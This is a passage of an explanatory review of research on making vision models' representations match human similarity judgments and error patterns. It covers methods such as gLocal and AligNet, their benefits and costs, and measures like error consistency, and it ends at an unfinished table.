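The simplest way to use such judgments is to keep the network fixed and adjust its output. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) kept a network's features and learned only how much weight to give each one when predicting people's similarity ratings. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues used a more flexible linear transform, x′ = Wx + b, where x is a picture's original vector, W is a matrix and b is a vector. They fitted W and b to maximize the probability of people's odd-one-out choices.

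The first version, called the naive transform, also penalized large entries in W. This lets the transform shrink any feature that doesn't help with the odd-one-out task. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 usually belong to different categories, so the task rarely requires the features that separate one breed of dog from another. In a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs still had the same nearest neighbor after the naive transform.

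The researchers' solution, gLocal, minimizes

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is the average negative log probability of people's choices. L_local measures how much the transform changes each ImageNet photograph's similarities to the other photographs, with most weight on its close neighbors. In the last term, I is the identity matrix, w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared entries. This term pulls W toward a matrix that would only rescale the representation. The constants α and λ set how much each term counts.

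With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbor. The last term accounted for most of this, because 73.7% still kept theirs without L_local. The table compares the transforms on one version of CLIP. Five-shot accuracy is for a simple classifier trained on five examples per class, averaged over several datasets. Anomaly detection measures how well the representation separates one class from everything else.

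| Representation | Agreement with THINGS choices | Five-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Naive transform | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |

The two transforms match people equally well, but the naive one lowers five-shot accuracy by 20 percentage points, while gLocal raises it by two. Agreement with people on broad comparisons therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a representation is still useful. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong choices, it either had no effect or did substantial harm, so the gains depended on what people had chosen.

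### AligNet, step by step

A linear transform can only rearrange information already in the representation. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) went further and retrained whole networks. Their method, AligNet, fits one network to human judgments and then uses it as a teacher for others.

The first step is to estimate how uncertain people are. A THINGS triplet normally has only one answer, so there are no vote shares to train on. The researchers used an existing statistical model called VICE, which learns from all the choices together and gives each object an average position and a spread along each dimension. They drew 50 sets of positions from VICE, calculated the choice probabilities for each set, and averaged them. This gives an estimated human label distribution for each triplet, but it doesn't show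 whether individual people were unsure or disagreed with each other.

Next, they fitted a linear transform to the teacher, a large image-and-text network called SigLIP-So400m. The loss is

L_soft = (1/n) Σₛ Σ p*ₛ log(p*ₛ / qₛ)

Here n is the number of triplets and s is one of them. The inner sum runs over the three pairs in the triplet. For each pair, p*ₛ is the estimated probability that people would find it the most similar, and qₛ is the transformed teacher's probability, calculated as in the cat, elephant and truck example. The whole expression is the KL divergence from the estimated human answers, averaged over triplets. The researchers added the same penalty as before, λ‖W − w̄I‖², to preserve the teacher's finer distinctions.

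The transform raised the teacher's agreement with THINGS choices from 44.2% to 61.7%, compared with a human ceiling that the researchers put at 66.67%.

They then applied the transformed teacher to ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and grouped the resulting vectors into 500 clusters. They made 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Networks trained on random triplets instead did substantially worse when they later had to learn classes from one example each, while triplets built from ImageNet's own class labels worked as well as those from clusters.

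The teacher labeled every triplet with three probabilities, one per pair. Finally, the researchers trained each student network to reproduce them, using the loss

L_AligNet = (1/B) Σₛ Σ tₛ log(tₛ / uₛ)

B is the number of triplets in a training batch, tₛ is the teacher's probability for a pair, and uₛ is the student's. If the teacher gives the three pairs 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss for that triplet is about 0.15.

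The method also divides the teacher's similarities by a temperature of τ′ = 1 and the student's by τ† = 100. Student similarities of 200, 100 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, which give the probabilities in the earlier table. Without the division, the first pair would get a probability of almost 100%.

The full training objective is

L_AligNet + λ‖θ* − θ†‖²

where θ* stands for the student's original weights and θ† for its current ones. The second term discourages the student from moving far from what it had already learned, and λ sets how strongly.

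The student trains on 10 million triplets labeled by the teacher, never directly on human answers. VICE is trained on people's choices, and the teacher's transform is trained on VICE's probabilities. People judged 1,854 photographs, while the teacher's labels cover a collection almost 700 times larger. Most of the training signal therefore comes from a model of human judgments, and students can learn its mistakes.

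In a longer preprint with the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that fine-tuning two networks directly on the human THINGS choices worked badly. It lowered the networks' accuracy at learning ImageNet classes from one example in almost every setting, and the networks matched people's THINGS choices less well than AligNet did. The researchers suggest that the random triplets and all-or-nothing answers in THINGS may be partly responsible. A lack of data may not be the main reason, because AligNet kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of the images or triplets.

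### Agreement with people at three levels

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions between objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset called Levels to test finer distinctions and to check the method on ImageNet photographs. For this dataset, 473 people picked the odd one out from triplets of images, with five people answering each triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

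The table gives the range of scores for seven student networks, which were originally trained on class labels, on captions or on images alone. Each score is how often a network chose the same picture as most people.

| Triplets | Agreement between people | Original networks | After AligNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 61.9% | 35–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 41–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70–94% | 93–94% |

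AligNet helped most with coarse triplets, as the researchers had predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, reached 61.3% on those triplets, so training on large amounts of text and images did not close the gap by itself.

Two of the AligNet scores are higher than the agreement between people, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, while a network's score compares the network with the majority of all five. Suppose 60% of people would choose one picture and 40% another. A network that always gives the more popular answer will match the majority of five people 68% of the time, while one person will match the majority of four others only about 53% of the time, if ties are broken at random.

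AligNet also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities and estimated human uncertainty from response times, since people take longer over difficult choices. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two measures was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original networks and between 0.48 and 0.51 after AligNet. The preprint's supplement gives the later correlations as close to 0.4, so their exact size is unclear. Response times are also a rough measure of uncertainty, because their correlation with disagreement among the five people was only 0.33 on coarse triplets.

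Other researchers have since confirmed the closer match to people's choices. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions and found that average accuracy on triplets rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The AligNet versions also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognizing objects, with the correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.40.

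### How much did the human judgments add?

Students might improve simply because they copy a large, capable teacher. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher not fitted to human judgments. The table shows three students' agreement with people on coarse Levels triplets.

| Student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
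| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The aligned teacher did better than the unaligned one by 12 to 19 percentage points, so the human judgments clearly matter. Their share of the total gain varies by model. The unaligned teacher provided almost two thirds of the gain for ViT-B and less than a quarter for SigLIP, and it made DINOv2 worse.

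On fine triplets, copying the teacher explains more of the improvement. ViT-B's agreement rose from 46% to 57% with the unaligned teacher and to 60% with the aligned one. The researchers were surprised that the human judgments helped at all here, because THINGS contains so little information about differences within a category. They suggest that the broad distinctions people make and the teacher's finer ones combine into a better representation overall.

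After AligNet training, ViT-B placed images from the same category closer together. Training with the unaligned teacher moved them farther apart, perhaps because that network relied more on color and style. For instance, only the aligned version placed two pictures of red pandas close together.

The researchers then chose 200 pairs of images on which the two versions disagreed most, with both images in each pair from the same ImageNet category. The aligned network rated half of the pairs as much more similar than the unaligned one did, and the other half as much less similar. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was on a scale from 1 to 5. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the aligned network had rated as more similar. The correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for the aligned network and −0.12 for the unaligned one, which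 was not significantly different from zero.

This is good evidence that AligNet brought the network's representation closer to how people judge similarity, even within categories. But participants were told to ignore superficial visual features, which would favor the aligned network if the other network relied on color and style. The test also used only extreme disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the difference matters on ordinary images.

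Training on human similarity judgments may not be the only way to give a network this kind of structure. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained on very coarse classes matched the similarities derived from THINGS better than any other network in the comparison. If a few broad labels are enough to produce this match, much of what a network learns from THINGS may be how to divide objects into groups such as animals, food and vehicles.

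### Learning new classes and coping with shifted images

AligNet's benefits extend beyond similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to their representations, a procedure called linear probing. In one-shot classification, where the classifier gets one labeled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. In the most striking case, DINOv2's accuracy at telling pet breeds apart rose 2.7-fold.

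AligNet also improved accuracy for every type of network on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test distribution shift by using different subtypes for training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, for example, and then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, the gains reached 9.5 percentage points.

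Better arrangement of broad categories could explain the BREEDS results. In the original ViT-B, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After AligNet training, they lay closer to other animals, so examples of one kind of animal became more useful for recognizing other kinds.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the unaligned teacher produced most of the one-shot improvement on its own, which weakens the one-shot results as evidence for the value of human judgments. They attribute the few-shot gains "in large part" to the teacher and the distillation method. The aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, and the difference was small but statistically significant. A developer who only wants one-shot accuracy could therefore get most of the benefit without collecting any similarity judgments.

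For BREEDS, the evidence that human judgments matter is more indirect. Some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four benchmarks, and the teacher improved on all four after training on the AligNet data. The teacher's improvement can't be explained by copying a stronger network, since it had none to copy. But training on clustered triplets might have helped regardless of where the labels came from.

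The researchers also trained a ViT-B from random starting weights on the AligNet data alone. It did almost as well as the pretrained students on THINGS and two of the BREEDS benchmarks, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. A network seems to learn how broad categories relate from AligNet's labels, but it needs other training to learn the details that separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

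### The same pictures in a different context

AligNet gives each image one fixed vector, so two images are equally similar in any context. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this as a limitation, because people's judgments depend on context. A horse-drawn cart can seem more similar to a canoe when someone is thinking about transport, or to a dog when they are thinking about animals.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let a fourth image change how the network compares the other three. In their method, the similarity of images i and j in context c is

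s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' vectors after a learned linear transform, rescaled to length 1. A small trained layer calculates the matrix A(c) from the context image. This matrix gives some directions in the representation more weight and others less. If A(c) were the identity matrix, the formula would give the ordinary dot product.

A simplified version with two features shows how this can reverse a choice. Each image has two numbers, the first for how animal-like it is and the second for how vehicle-like it is. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse cart is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a picture of a deer doubles the weight of the first feature and halves the weight of the second.

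| Pair | Without context | With a deer as context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and horse cart | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Canoe and horse cart | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | 0 |

Without context, the canoe and the cart are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. Adding the deer as context makes the dog and the cart the closest pair, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. The choices changed in the same way in one of Born and colleagues' real examples, which used these four kinds of image. The context-sensitive model chose the canoe, as people did, while the model without context chose the dog.

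They tested the method on about 126,000 held-out trials, using the original and AligNet versions of three networks.

| Network | Unchanged | Learned transform, no context | Learned transform with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
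| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 7 to 10 percentage points for every network, including those AligNet had already made more humanlike. AligNet made little difference to SigLIP once the researchers had trained SigLIP for this task, but it still added 13 points to ViT.

Born and colleagues built their dataset in a way that probably inflates the benefit of context. People in the original experiment saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. They never chose an odd one out. Born and colleagues combined the two picked images with one the person had not picked, counted the unpicked image as the odd one out, and used the central image as the context. A model given the context could therefore score well by finding the image least like it, while the model without context never received the image that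 had determined the right answer. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two picked images are more like each other than like the third. A cleaner test would show people the same three images in several contexts and check whether their choices change as the model predicts.

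## When does moving a model toward human representations help, and when does it cost?

Using the same human similarity judgments, gLocal raised CLIP's five-shot accuracy by two percentage points, while the naive transform lowered it by 20. To find a general pattern, some researchers survey existing models to see whether the more human-like ones perform better. Others change how human-like a model is and measure the effect on its performance. Surveys can cover hundreds of models, but another factor, such as more training data, may make a model both more human-like and more capable. Experiments can test whether making a model more human-like causes its performance to change, but each has tried only a few models and methods.

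Training a network to match brain activity can lower its accuracy, even if more accurate networks generally match brain activity better. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) measured how well networks' representations predicted brain activity in people and monkeys looking at the same images. Across existing networks, those that classified images more accurately also predicted brain activity better. But when the researchers trained networks on the brain recordings, prediction improved and accuracy fell. In a small vision transformer, the average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks changed in the same directions. These changes are small, and brain recordings are not similarity judgments.

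### The U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 ImageNet-trained networks with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They also tested how well each network learned the classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 1 to 80 examples per class. The most human-like networks learned best, the least human-like came second, and those in the middle did worst, so performance plotted against alignment is roughly U-shaped.

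Accuracy on unusual images followed the same pattern. The table gives averages for three groups of five networks.

| Test images | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks often misclassify) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, statues) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

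These small groups make the relation look stronger than it is. Across all 491 networks, after correcting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between a network's accuracy on these images and its squared distance from average alignment was only 0.17 to 0.24. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation between networks in learning from one example.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U shape from information theory. In their analysis, a teacher describes a new object to a student through comparisons such as "it is closer to a cat than to a truck". If the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on some comparisons, each comparison gives less than one bit, by the same formula as for noisy soft-label comparisons. At 10% disagreement, a comparison gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many as a perfectly aligned student. At 30%, the student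 needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough. At 90%, a comparison again gives 0.53 bits, because a student who knows that most comparisons are reversed can flip them.

The theory doesn't fit the data as well as the matching shapes suggest. Its low point is at 50% disagreement, the level expected by chance, while the low point in the data is near the average network. The two coincide only if the average network agrees with people no more often than chance, which seems unlikely because ordinary networks usually beat chance at predicting people's similarity choices.

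The left side of the U may instead come from particular families of models. All the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. The right side could come from pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, which seemed to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that increasing a network's alignment can do harm if the new level falls in the middle range, but they compared finished networks and didn't change the alignment of any of them.

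The relation also weakened on images unlike those used to measure alignment. It was weaker for pictures of clothing than for CIFAR-100, and weaker still for handwritten digits.

### Which kind of alignment?

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether human-like networks are harder to fool with tiny changes to an image's pixels. They scored 118 networks on 106 benchmarks and attacked them at three strengths with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

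Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between networks. Similarity to human behavior explained 7%, and only under the weakest attack. A group of engineering benchmarks predicted robustness best, explaining up to 27%, but they mostly test performance on distorted or shifted images, so they don't really measure similarity to people.

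Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those about texture or shape. Hoak and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks measure a preference for texture over shape. However, the benchmarks they name that use images with conflicting texture and shape give higher scores to networks that choose the shape, so those results link robustness to the more human preference. The search also covered 318 correlations (106 benchmarks at three attack strengths), of which about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

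Surveys can disagree about whether more accurate models are more or less aligned with people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced alignment with human perception, although they usually raise classification accuracy. It measured alignment using TID2013, a dataset of human judgments about the quality of distorted pictures. A network can become better at grouping animals together while its responses to blur and noise become less human-like, so alignment as measured in one survey may have little to do with alignment as measured in another.

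When alignment and performance rise together, scale is a plausible cause of both. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* that more accurate vision models were more similar to one another and to human brain activity. All three properties were associated with a lower local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which an image's nearest neighbors differ from it. Larger models and more training data lowered that dimension.

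Results for language models are similarly mixed. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two objects was more like a third. Models that agreed more with people tended to score higher on standard tests, with correlations ranging from 0.36 for a test of multistep reasoning to 0.74 for BigBenchHard, a broad collection of hard tasks. The strongest predictor of agreement was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and could easily raise test scores as well. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard but agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores did.

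### Training on people's judgments of pose, color and number

*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on gains and losses. It used NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. For each triplet, people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference image. The three images show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, color or the number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets on which all 6 to 10 raters agreed, so it contains no human uncertainty.

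If d is the distance between two images in the network's representation (one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors), the loss for one triplet is

L = max(0, 0.05 − [d(reference, rejected) − d(reference, chosen)])

The loss is zero when the rejected image is at least 0.05 farther from the reference than the chosen one. If the rejected image is at a distance of 0.30 and the chosen one is at 0.28, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03.

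The researchers tuned several networks this way and compared each with its original version. Each comparison in the table covers one network on one measure. The counts for clothing search and classification are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped |
| --- | --- |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's photograph | 18 of 18 |
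| Marking which pixels belong to which object | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating distance from the camera | 27 of 36 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

Some gains were large. After tuning, a combination of three networks ranked the right garment first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. Classification accuracy fell by as much as 6.7 percentage points, and Sundaram and colleagues mention flower species and pet breeds among the datasets where it dropped.

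The kind of judgment also mattered. The researchers repeated the training with the same number of triplets from THINGS, from BAPPS, a dataset of distorted image patches, and from ImageNet's class labels. On counting and clothing search, training on THINGS made the network worse, while the other two made little difference. Choosing between an airplane, an elephant and a football teaches a network about categories, which doesn't help much with counting. AligNet used THINGS to improve one-shot classification, so it can still be useful for other tasks.

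None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the human judgments, because the four datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. Shuffling the human choices within NIGHTS would show how much of the gain depends on what people chose.

### Teaching a multimodal model why people chose

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, October 2026) applied the THINGS judgments to Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle both images and text. The researchers started from the 66 properties that Hebart and colleagues had derived from people's odd-one-out choices. For each triplet, they removed one property at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They presumed that the property whose removal changed that probability most was the reason for the choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that property,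 and the researchers trained Qwen3-VL on the explanation and the choice together.

Some of the explanations are strained. In one example, the odd one out among a corset, bacon and a piggy bank was the corset, with food as the presumed reason. The explanation suggested that savings in the piggy bank might pay for bacon. Another model judged only 70% of a sample of explanations logically valid.

The training still brought the models closer to people. The table compares the trained models with the originals, which reasoned step by step before choosing. MMMU is a test of college-level questions with images, and MMBench tests a wide range of visual skills.

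| Model size (parameters) | Human choices matched | MMMU | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

The models remain well below the noise ceiling for human choices, which is 68.7%. The test triplets were new but used the same 1,854 objects as the training triplets, so this is a weak test of generalization.

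The average loss on MMBench was small, but scores on some types of question changed much more. Accuracy on questions about spatial relationships fell in all three models, from 67% to 49% in the smallest, while accuracy on questions about physical properties rose by 3 to 16 points. The models may have learned to attend more to what objects are like and less to where they are. But the spatial scores are consistent with a set of only about 81 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. About three quarters of the training examples were general image-and-text tasks, which could also have caused some of the gains and losses.

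### Why a closer match can cost accuracy

People's similarity judgments leave out distinctions that some tasks need. Two flowers of different species may look almost the same to most people if they have the same color and pose, but a flower classifier has to tell them apart. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS makes such fine-grained categories harder for a model to distinguish.

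Giving one property more weight in a representation can also give others less. Suppose each dog photograph's vector has one part for pose and another for breed, and that pose accounts for a share *a* of the vector's squared length. If the parts for different poses are orthogonal, and so are the parts for different breeds, the cosine similarity of two photographs is *a* when they share only a pose and 1 − *a* when they share only a breed. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the first similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the second from 0.5 to 0.1.

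A classifier with plenty of examples can partly compensate by giving more weight to the numbers that encode breed, but it may not learn to do this from only a few. If those numbers shrink far enough, noise will hide them.

There is little evidence that networks run out of capacity. If they did, larger models should lose less, but the largest Qwen3-VL model lost the most on MMBench. That model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, however, so this is not a clean test. Some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting, since narrow training can overwrite other skills whatever the labels are. In experiments by Sundaram and colleagues, even training on triplets made from ImageNet's class labels, with no human similarity judgments, generally lowered classification accuracy, though often by less than training on NIGHTS did.

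### Can a penalty prevent the loss?

People often respond that developers can avoid most of the harm by penalizing the model for moving away from its original state. The best evidence is gLocal, whose penalty preserved most photographs' nearest neighbors even without its other safeguard. The full method still matched people as well as the naive transform did, so protecting the representation did not reduce alignment in this case.

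gLocal leaves the network itself unchanged, however. AligNet retrains the network and penalizes changes to its weights, and it improved most one-shot results. Muttenthaler and colleagues also checked AligNet on BAPPS, which tests a much lower-level kind of similarity than the one they had trained. The effects were very small and mostly positive. But AligNet differs from direct training on human choices in its teacher, its soft labels and its selection of triplets, so its success doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Finding out would require retraining the same network on the same judgments with several strengths of penalty.

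Other ways of limiting how much a model changes have not eliminated the loss in performance. Sundaram and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and their networks still got worse at classifying natural images. They may have trained for too long. The main experiments allowed up to eight passes through the data and kept the version that best predicted human judgments, but on clothing search the benefit began to shrink after about 1,000 steps, a little over one pass. Stopping earlier might have protected classification too, but they tested training length only on clothing search.

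Developers can also keep training a model on its original kind of task. Gokce and colleagues alternated training on brain recordings with ordinary ImageNet training, and the small vision transformer still lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. E and colleagues mixed in general examples to prevent forgetting, and their largest model still lost 3.6 points on MMBench.

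## Do these models make human-like errors on unfamiliar inputs?

Training on human labels or similarity judgments has often made networks more accurate on images unlike those they were trained on, but equally accurate systems can fail on different images. If a person and a network classify the same 100 distorted photographs and each gets 80 right, they may have missed the same 20 or two completely different sets of 20.

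### Measuring shared mistakes

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency to tell such cases apart. Two accurate systems will often agree by chance, simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two systems agree on a photograph if both are right or both are wrong about it. If their accuracies are a and b and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For two systems that are each 80% accurate, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 74 of 100 photographs, that is 6 more than expected.

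| | Network right | Network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 67 | 13 |
| Person wrong | 13 | 7 |

Error consistency is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. The person and the network share seven mistakes, compared with the four expected by chance. The score would be 1 if they had missed the same 20 photographs and −0.25 if they had shared no mistakes.

The formula also limits how human-like a very accurate network can look. Once a network is more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy lower the highest error consistency it can reach. Suppose a person is right on 80% of photographs and a network on 95%. Even if the person also missed every photograph the network got wrong, error consistency would be only 0.35. If the network made no errors at all, it would be zero.

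Error consistency does not account for which wrong answer each system gave. If a person calls a cat a dog and the network calls it a truck, this counts as agreement because both are wrong. Misclassification agreement measures how often the two systems gave the same wrong answer on photographs they both got wrong, with the same correction for chance. Suppose they both miss the same 50 photographs and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them, and five matches would be expected by chance given how often each system gives each answer. Misclassification agreement is then (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.33.

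These measures need a lot of data. In the example with 80% accuracy, the standard error of error consistency is roughly 0.14 with 100 photographs and 0.04 with 1,000. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to distinguish one model from another.

### Distortions on a scale of human difficulty

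Most of the evidence comes from a benchmark called model-vs-human. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Many of the photographs were blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted, at several strengths. Averaging over all the strengths mixes nearly clear photographs with ones that nobody can recognize, and there is no obvious way to match a level of blur to an equivalent level of noise.

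Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the distortions on one scale by measuring how much each one lowers people's accuracy. They first convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln[a / (1 − a)], which spreads out differences near 100%. The score for a distortion is

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

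On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowered people's accuracy to 50% (a logit of zero) would therefore score about −7.6. On this scale, certain levels of blur and high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail) are about equally hard, although the pictures look very different.

The scores fell into four groups, or regimes. Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches; vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. For each model, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average between people.

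| Regime | People's performance | Which models erred most like people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | About normal | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Much worse | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Excluded |

Convolutional networks did well under mild distortion, but their error consistency with people was close to zero under heavy blur or noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape partly intact, so a network that relies on texture can give the same answers as people for different reasons. A close match on slightly unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence of a close match on very unfamiliar ones. The ranking doesn't show that architecture is the cause, because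 the vision-language models also learned from different data.

In both regimes, people agreed with each other far more than any model agreed with them. Under mild distortion, people tended to miss the same photographs and often gave the same wrong answer. Some pictures seem to contain a misleading cue that fools many people. Some of these cues also misled the models, but one person's mistakes still predicted another person's better than they predicted a model's.

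### How much of the gap is a matter of blur?

Part of this gap closes without training on human judgments. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to existing networks. The table shows model-vs-human results for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and for Imagen, an image generator that held the previous record for error consistency when used as a classifier.

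| System | Error consistency with people | Accuracy | Shape chosen over texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.43 | 72% | 96% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% | 99% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% | 60% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% | 96% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap between OpenCLIP and people and lowered the network's accuracy by six percentage points, to the human level. Random extra mistakes would have reduced error consistency, so blurring must have made the network fail more often on the pictures that people find hard. Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur imitates human eyesight, which picks up little fine detail in a fifth of a second. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on this benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Still, researchers who claim that human labels produce human-like errors should have to show that the labels work better than blurring,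 which is very easy to do.

The training objective matters too. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* kept the architecture and data fixed and varied the balance between classifying images and modeling what images look like. Error consistency was highest for a mixture of the two. This is a cleaner comparison than a survey of finished models, but the training also used no human judgments.

Newer models can reach human levels of agreement on at least one other task, visual grouping. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on it and found that 34 were more accurate than people. Only four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency between people. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. On a newer set of distorted photographs, *LAION-C* (2025) found error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, which its researchers still consider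 a large difference.

### Robust classifiers can have different categories

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when pixels change slightly, by training it on images altered to fool it. If it also gave classifiers human-like categories, developers could get those categories without collecting human judgments. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether it does, using four robust ImageNet classifiers, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

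They picked two classifiers and two classes, such as lion and golden retriever, and searched for an image that one classifier would confidently call a lion and the other a golden retriever. The search minimized

−ln f(A) − ln g(B)

where f(A) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class A, and g(B) is the probability that the second gives to class B. This is close to zero only when both are confident in their different answers. An image-generating network, BigGAN, produced every candidate. In earlier work, searches that changed pixels directly had often ended in patterns that people couldn't recognize, while BigGAN's images all contained something that looked like an object.

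The experiment used 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people each chose between the two classes for 168 images, so ten people judged each image.

| What predicted a person's choice | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
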